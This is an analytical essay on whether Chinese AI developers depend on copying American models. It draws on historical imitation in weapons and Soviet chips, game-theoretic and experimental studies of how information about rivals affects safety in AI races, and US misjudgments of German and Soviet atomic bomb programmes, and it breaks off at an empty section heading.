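Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, according to Hindustan Times. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and might not even if the boat slowed down. In the equations, the skier is the follower with r = 0.

The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model with new abilities. Chinese developers have also followed American ones in deciding what to build. A source told the newsletter's author that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design.

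DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that if China did not close the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that Chinese breakthroughs optimised AI models without developing the underlying principles.

All three executives know their own companies' research, and none of them gains customers by admitting to dependence. But they were also urging people to be more original, which gave them a reason to describe the dependence in strong terms. The regular interval of four to six months is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because a developer working alone on the same ideas, with a fraction of the chips, would also tend to arrive some months later.

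A reader of AI Under Heaven instead compared the follower to a racing car that sits in a rival's slipstream to save fuel and then pulls out to overtake. The main difference from the water-skier is that the car has its own engine. Chinese developers can plainly make progress on their own, as DeepSeek's work on efficiency shows, so r is above zero. Nobody knows whether r is closer to 2 or to 10, and the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on which it is.

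r could also change once the leader slowed down. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distil from Claude "just to be fast", because they are short of chips and good data and competition is fierce. Letting somebody else try a new idea first is also safer for a developer with little money. Both reasons weaken when there is less to copy. Some of the chips and researchers now devoted to imitation would move to original work, and r would rise. The equations hold r fixed, so they probably understate how much a follower would gain from a long slowdown.

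ByteDance is trying this switch without waiting for the leader to slow down. Suppose its ban on distillation halves k from 2 to 1. To stay four months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year, ByteDance would have to double what its own research adds, from 5 points a year to 10. If it gave up every kind of imitation, the gap would keep growing until its own research matched the leader's pace. The ban does not go that far, since staff can still read papers and hire people.

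Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* cites the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who disputes The Information's account that ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models to avoid trouble with Washington. Luo's sources said TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight in the decision.

### What copying cost other industries

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first study to compare the cost and time of imitating a new product with those of inventing it, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected figures from American companies on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating companies estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take.

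On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, measured from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale. For about half of the products, though, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For one product in seven, imitation cost no less than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from earlier work that competitors lacked and that no patent disclosed.

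If the average held for AI, a leader that took ten months to develop a model would have a seven-month lead over a follower that began work on the day of its release. Epoch AI's average lag for China is also seven months, though the match may be a coincidence. Patents did little to stop imitators. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%.

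Mansfield's companies were copying products from their own industries in their own country. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) studied the harder problem of copying a rival power's best weapons. They argue that an imitator needs the laboratories, factories and skilled people to use foreign knowledge, which together they call absorptive capacity. It also needs access to the knowledge itself, which they say is increasingly tacit, meaning that it exists in a team's experience and nobody has written it down.

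Their main comparison is between German battleships and Chinese fighter aircraft. Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade when Dreadnought appeared, yet it matched the design within three to five years. Some of its equipment was better. Six inches of German armour plate stopped about as much as eight inches of one British make. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

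China had a lot of help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter, including foreign investment, joint ventures and an enormous amount of stolen data. Twenty years after the programme began, its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a tiny flaw in one of them can be fatal.

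Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. The US Navy took ten years to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made in the 1980s and needed again to refurbish its nuclear warheads, because few records existed and most of the experts had left.

Germany and China are only two cases, and they differed in much besides the complexity of what they copied. Japan is a useful third case because it copied both simpler and more complex weapons. Its navy relied on British-built ships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was among the world leaders in high technology, yet the fighter it built from an American design was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

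China's progress since 2019 makes the argument look too pessimistic about the long run. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had spent over $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (19FortyFive, 2026) reports that the J-20 is now entering service with a Chinese engine that is more powerful on paper than the F-22's but has yet to prove reliable. *Something old, something new* (The Strategist, 2025) says that two new combat aircraft that came to light at the end of 2024 should have ended the idea that Chinese industry just copies the West. Copying took China decades, but it doesn't seem to have prevented original work.

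### Soviet chips

The Soviet Union is the best-known example of a country that copied and stayed behind. AI Under Heaven retells a story from *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry, in which an official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations".

This strategy brought results for a time. In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), the agency's director, William Casey, wrote that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five. He also claimed that every Soviet single-chip integrated circuit was a copy of an American design. He was probably exaggerating, since he was arguing for tighter controls on technology, and a year later the agency's analysts described one Soviet microprocessor as evidence of original design.

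The same analysts found that Soviet copies of six American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. Soviet engineers had made progress, but the West and Japan had advanced so fast that the analysts expected the American lead to grow for the rest of the 1980s. In the equations, a pure copier lags by 1/k years, so a five-year lag corresponds to a k of 0.2, a tenth of the value in the AI example.

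Copying was slow partly because chips are hard to manufacture even with complete instructions. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a finished factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that the company stopped making that same year. The factory was rated to produce 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its rated output for that period, because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

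Scale also mattered, because large volumes quickly expose problems in a production line. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In *Chip War*, a review of Miller's book, Flamm (2024) adds that the cost of each chip falls as a company's total output grows, so early producers keep an advantage. Individual chip companies that tried to be "fast followers" also usually did badly.

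The CIA report also contains a rough test of what happens when a leader slows down. In the 1970s American companies lost interest in magnetic-core memory as semiconductor memory replaced it. The Soviet lag in magnetic cores still stayed at about five years, as the equations predict for a follower with no research of its own. This is only one small example, and the Soviets may have lost interest in the technology too.

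Copying also displaced original work, so r fell as k rose. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, describes how the Soviet Union pirated IBM's 360 design, began buying Western computers, and then dropped most of its independent computer development. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, judged that copying had narrowed the Western lead but left the Soviet Union following the West's direction and dependent on it for innovation.

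The lag of about five years may overstate how far behind the best Soviet engineers were. Flamm notes that the CIA compared chips sold to civilians, while the military could get better ones. In the mid-1980s, the National Security Agency found that electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow contained devices that recorded what people typed. The devices' circuits were advanced enough to impress the agency's engineers.

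### How AI differs from battleships, fighters and chips

AI models are much easier to copy than any of these machines. A follower can train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives, whereas a fighter's appearance reveals little about how to build it. The follower can also test its copy within hours and try again. A model that is slightly worse than the original still works, but a slightly faulty jet engine may explode. These differences are probably why AI followers trail by months when Soviet chipmakers trailed by years.

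Absorptive capacity matters in AI too, and much of the knowledge needed to run large-scale reinforcement learning is tacit. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, a short 2019 Washington Post article by Gilli and Gilli, argues that stolen data help most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. The leading Chinese AI developers fit that description better than the Soviet chip industry did, so they would gain more from each thing they copied but would also manage more easily without it.

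Chinese AI developers also work under very different conditions from their Soviet counterparts, which should raise r. The CIA blamed the Soviet lag on central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and managers with no reason to take risks. Chinese developers compete fiercely for customers, publish many of their methods and can learn from one another's open models.

Chinese developers' weak point is chips. They can reproduce an American model's abilities within months, but China can't reproduce the hardware behind it nearly as fast. If American developers halved their pace, the Chinese lag in models would probably shrink somewhat, because r is clearly not zero. How much further it shrank, and whether any Chinese developer took the lead, would depend largely on how many chips Chinese developers could get for their own experiments.

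## Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer or more dangerous?

A developer sets its pace partly by where it thinks its rivals are. Accurate knowledge can make a race safer by stopping developers from rushing to beat a rival who is far behind. But two developers that learn they are almost level may both cut their safety work to get in front. In formal models of these races, which effect is larger depends on how much luck is involved and on what the rivals learn about each other.

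### A race in which the best score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

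score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much the race depends on capability, and the larger it is, the less a team can gain by skipping precautions.

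Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They compare three cases: each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's.

With full information, suppose the leader is Δ ahead of the second team in capability and chooses safety s. To beat it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

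s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. For example, if the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Its score is then 1.2, which the second team could match only by taking no precautions.

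If the teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety level s. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth es. But its chance of causing a disaster also rises by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, this gives s = 1, or complete safety.

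A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, s = c/2. Weak teams take the largest risks because their precautions matter only if they win, which they seldom do.

Here is the risk of disaster for some pairs of teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
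|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0% | 75% | 70% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Full information makes the first race completely safe and the second very dangerous. On average it increases the danger, because close races are common. The leader can be completely safe without losing the race only if it is at least 1 point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races. In 44% of races, the gap is below half a point and the risk of disaster is over 50%.

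Even in this model, more information sometimes lowers the risk. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everyone knows everything. With the same enmity and µ = 2, full information instead raises the risk, from 19% to 23%. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner can be reckless only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. With full information, a close second place is enough to make the winner reckless.

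The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, at µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 60% when no team has any information and about 67% in each of the other conditions.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the condition in which teams know nothing, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the relevant comparison for them is between knowing only their own position and also knowing their rivals'.

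### Adding luck to the race

In a real race, the more capable side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let luck affect the result. Two states compete, and a state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

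where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the race's decisiveness, which describes how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the state with the better performance becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

Decisiveness matters most when the two states are equally capable and know it. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. As before, each extra win is worth enmity times s, and the cut costs the state ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at

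s = 2 / (m × enmity),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With enmity of 0.9, this gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.3 in performance | Safety level of two equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 77% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.11 | 89% |

Full information therefore leads rivals to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut their precautions if they find they are close. The cuts shrink quickly as decisiveness falls, because a small cut then gains a rival little. When each state knows only its own capability, the main danger comes from weak states that take risks without knowing how far behind they are, and their behaviour changes much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

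Full information, where both states know both capabilities, is safer than private information, where each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. With enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the order reverses at m = 6, where a state with a performance lead of 0.3, about a fifth of the range of capability, wins six races out of seven. Knowing neither capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, and for much of the range it is the safest of the three conditions.

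The 2013 model gives the opposite answer at high enmity mainly because it assumes that the developer with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues recover its formulas by letting m grow without limit. They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This change makes the model fit AI better, since every developer runs and releases its own models. Risk then rises in all three conditions, because each side bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

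They expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody is sure what will work, and high when a field is well established or a race is almost over. On that view, sharing information helps early and does harm late. It is hard to tell which stage AI is in now. First place has been changing hands every few months, so a small lead evidently does little yet to determine who wins. But if AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might decide the race.

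Each side's choices depend on how decisive it believes the race to be. The model assumes that both sides know m, but a government that wrongly thought a three-month lead would be permanent would cut precautions just as readily as one that was right. Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

### A hostile follower that is only a little behind

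In both of these models, each side makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race that continues over many periods. Each side's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so a follower can catch up with or overtake the leader. In every period, a side can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

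If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is far behind, the follower deploys a risky version only if it catches up, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, it gambles by deploying early, since it probably cannot win any other way. The shared risk then falls if the follower catches up.

Stafford and colleagues compare AI developers to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level can each hope to win fairly, and one who is far behind gives up. A runner who is a few metres behind is the one tempted to take a short cut. The leading developer may also take more risks once it sees that a close follower is about to do so.

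This changes which discoveries about a rival are dangerous. In the 2013 model, an exact tie is the worst case because the leader has no margin to use for safety. Here, a small gap between enemies is worse than a tie. Both sides can see each other's knowledge, so the model contains no mistaken estimates, but its results suggest what effect they would have. A hostile follower that thinks it is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble, but it may start to if a better estimate puts its lag at four months instead of 12.

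The model also implies that safety research can raise the overall risk. Making a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer tempts players to deploy it instead of a weaker one. But past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. That level is lower when enmity between players is high, because they would deploy the powerful version anyway.

### Finding out late that a rival has stopped

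In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a different kind of information. The two companies they consider know each other's abilities, but one may not know whether the other has stopped.

Both companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, after which it cannot start again. Each company's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves. While at least one company is still advancing, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at a rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have.

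When λ is above α, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If each company can immediately see what the other does, this preference is enough to end the race, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and follow. Both therefore stop at the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit.

Now suppose that the rival notices only after a delay. In the meantime it keeps advancing and taking customers, and the company that stopped is still exposed to a disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is shorter than

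(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where r is the rate at which companies discount future profits. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. Other equilibria in which both stop still exist, so a long delay makes ruin possible without making it inevitable.

In the paper's example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If these are yearly rates, racing leads to disaster after a year on average, and a company does better by stopping first as long as its rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. The limit is this long because a patient company values a safe future highly. Even with a 15-year average delay, the rival has a 6% chance of noticing before disaster strikes, which is enough to make stopping the better choice. For a less patient company, with an r of 1, the limit would be a year and a half.

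Shorter delays do not remove the problem entirely. Each company would still prefer the other to stop first, so both continue for a while past the point where they should have stopped. But a company gains little by outlasting a rival that will notice almost immediately, so when news travels fast, the extra time is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

All this assumes that each company trusts the other to stop when stopping makes sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may never stop, whatever happens. Both companies then race forever in every equilibrium if trust is low enough, but stopping first is worth the risk if trust is high.

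Between these, better information can make things worse before it makes them better. Using the same yearly rates, suppose each company gives its rival only an 8% chance of being one that would ever stop:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Over 28 months | The companies may stop together, or may race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | They race forever in every equilibrium |
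| Under 7 months | A company can gain by stopping first |

When two companies have agreed to stop on a certain date but would be slow to learn whether the other had stopped, they may as well keep to the date, because waiting for proof would take too long. If they would find out faster, each can wait for proof, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first and trusting the rival to follow makes sense only when they would find out faster still. A partial improvement in monitoring, such as a yearly inspection where there was none before, could therefore destroy an agreement that had worked on trust.

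### Hiding progress between releases

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. There is no danger as long as the leader stays level with safety research. If the leader gets ahead, a disaster becomes possible, and pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

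The companies want to maximise profits, which again depend on α and β. Suppose both can see each other's progress and the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If both race instead of pacing, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk is below this amount, both do better by racing, so pacing collapses. If a company's rival is racing anyway, racing instead of pacing raises its growth by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because it avoids falling behind. When the risk is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. When the risk is between the two amounts, the companies may end up either pacing or racing, although both would earn more by pacing.

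Hidden progress matters most in this middle range. Suppose a company's new models become visible only when it deploys them, a time L after it builds them. A company that secretly goes to full speed can then race for that long before its rival finds out and starts racing too. The rival never recovers the lost ground, which is (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of a company doing safety research as a fraction of full speed. If L is half a year and g is one half, the cheater gains a permanent lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. This lead grows with L, which makes cheating more tempting.

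How long a delay pacing can survive depends on how frightening a race would be. The figures below come from the paper's equations, with invented yearly values of α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3:

| Chance of disaster within a year of being ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 33% | None: pacing fails at any delay |
| 45% | 1 month |
| 53% | 3 months |
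| 59% | 7 months |
| 63% or more | Any length |

These risks are enormous because profits in the example grow very fast and the companies care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would accept pacing at much lower risks. Only the way the limit changes carries over to real developers. In this example, a six-week delay, like the one before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would break an agreement at a yearly risk of 45% but not at 53%.

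A developer that wants its rivals to slow down could therefore gain by letting them see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators based inside companies, as METR's staff now are at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. But openness makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. With any delay in deployment, both companies racing at full speed remains an equilibrium, and the model does not determine which outcome they get.

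### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that everyone calculates correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do by pairing online volunteers as rival companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did.

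A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

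The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions. The results did not support either of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

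The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, for a player who had chosen Safe and was at the average position, an opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much thinner. It depends on what both players did in the previous round, as the same analysis shows:

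| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | Falls by 26% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | Falls by 7% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | Rises by 19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | Rises by 23% |

Players who were behind were thus more inclined to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had been safe, but less inclined after they had chosen Unsafe themselves. Even the 26% figure is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis that ignores how the variables interact, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front.

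Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not establish cause and effect. The experiment also cannot show whether information about a rival makes a race safer, because every player could see the opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. A direct test would hide the opponent's progress from half of the pairs and make a disaster hurt both players.

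### Ability, progress and conduct

The models' conclusions about information seem to differ partly because they cover different kinds of information. In the two models of a single choice, the information is about ability, which is fixed before the race begins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each side knows the other's current progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, the uncertainty is about the rival's conduct, specifically whether it has stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers both progress and conduct, because an unreleased model shows a company's progress and is also evidence that the company has broken its promise to go slowly.

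*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers uncertainty about the technology rather than about the rival. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the states are less certain that superintelligence can be built, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither can be confident that racing would gain it anything.

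| Work | What the players may not know | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Their own and their rivals' ability | More danger at high enmity, sometimes less at low enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, in a race with luck | Knowing the rival's ability reduces danger unless the race is highly decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | Nothing about each other's current progress | Not examined |
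| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | Less danger, except at some middling levels of trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | What the rival has built but not deployed | Pacing becomes easier to sustain |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether the technology is possible | Certainty encourages racing |

Developers can gauge a rival's ability from estimates of its chips and staff, and its progress from benchmark scores, which arrive only when a model comes out. They have very little evidence about its conduct, such as whether it has slowed a training run this month, yet in Fudenberg and Koh's two models, knowing a rival's conduct does the most to sustain an agreement.

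In principle, rivals could learn whether each is keeping to an agreed pace without learning who is ahead. An evaluator with access to both companies could confirm that they were complying and publish nothing about their scores. Each company would then know that the other was not cheating, but not whether the race was close enough to make cutting precautions worthwhile. However, the evaluator would have to measure both companies' progress to check their pace, so it would hold the information each company most wanted about the other.

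## How did earlier rivals misjudge each other, and what did the errors cost?

Historians can check how accurately rivals in the nuclear arms race judged each other, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Governments have declassified many of their secret estimates, and we now know roughly how far each side had got. The United States overestimated Germany in the early 1940s, underestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and overestimated it in the late 1950s.

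### The German atomic bomb

German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. Many people therefore thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. HistoryNet adds that the Germans quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water for use in reactors. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who had no intelligence about what the Germans were doing, warned that if they knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready.

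That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) explains that his armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons.

The Americans found this out through the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed their armies into Europe. The Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb, sent the team, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces what it found. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, knew many European physicists but nothing about the American bomb, so he could not reveal anything about it if the Germans captured him. In September 1944 the team made a worrying discovery: a Belgian company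 had shipped over 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany.

The team found the answer in Strasbourg, which it entered on 25 November. Several German physicists were hiding in a hospital, disguised as medical staff. They told their interrogators very little, but Goudsmit learned what he needed from their papers, much of which was ordinary gossip between colleagues. As late as August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun experiments towards a reactor, while the Americans had had a working one since December 1942. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. He later joked that the US government might have spent more on his mission than Germany had on its whole project.

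The Manhattan Project went on regardless. Its head, General Leslie Groves, reported that the papers tended to confirm that Germany was behind, and in December an American agent went to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich to check further. But fear of Germany was no longer the main reason for the work. The bomb was nearly ready, and the United States was still fighting Japan, which American intelligence had never considered a serious nuclear rival. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only physicist who left Los Alamos because the Germans had given up. Some of the uranium that the Alsos team recovered in Belgium and France went into the Hiroshima bomb.

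A decision can be right even if the estimate behind it turns out to be wrong. In 1942, even a modest chance that only Hitler would have the bomb could justify the expense of the Manhattan Project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project, but argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it. The project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, made nuclear weapons available sooner, and gave the Soviet Union something to copy.

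### The Soviet atomic bomb

Groves had taken German scientists very seriously, but he thought the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. When senators challenged this figure in November 1945, he replied that it might be too low. Houghton collects several such forecasts, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, adds those of the CIA and its British counterparts:

| Who | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
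|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate in chemistry | November 1945 | About 1948 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 and August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Steury remarks that the CIA's forecasts had become more precise but less accurate as its analysts worked on them.

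The analysts' main mistake was underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore there, and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. But a country can also use poor ore if it is willing to process enough of it, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The CIA had good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium ore than the agency estimated. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, revealed that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium. The CIA's analysts saw that this did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore, but they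 did not change the estimate.

The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would follow the American timetable. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the American one of December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the earliest date the analysts would accept for a Soviet test was January 1950. By mid-1949 they had signs of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb. An estimate published by the National Security Archive suggests that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, because the Americans had done so during the war.

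Other evidence was correct but misleading. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that Soviet leaders had been seriously disturbed by their project's lack of progress the previous summer, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. This was misleading because leaders can be unhappy with a project that is still further along than its rival estimates.

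Prejudice also contributed. A joke of the time was that nobody needed to fear Soviet agents with atomic bombs in suitcases, because the Soviets would first have to invent the suitcase. Scientists who had worked with Soviet physicists before the war knew better, but many of them had lost influence in Washington by calling for international control of atomic energy.

Houghton blames the failure largely on organisation. Groves had run a centralised effort against Germany, and nobody did the same for the Soviet Union, as Jackson summarises the argument in *Book Review Roundtable*. This helps explain why analysts ignored the Bitterfeld calcium. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the decisive evidence about Germany came from a city Allied troops had just captured, and no American team could search a Soviet laboratory.

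The United States discovered the test only because it had begun looking for one. In 1947 the Army assigned its air force to detect foreign nuclear explosions, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft were routinely collecting air samples. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Burr (2009) notes that CIA analysts nevertheless repeated the mid-1953 forecast on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test.

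### How much did espionage explain?

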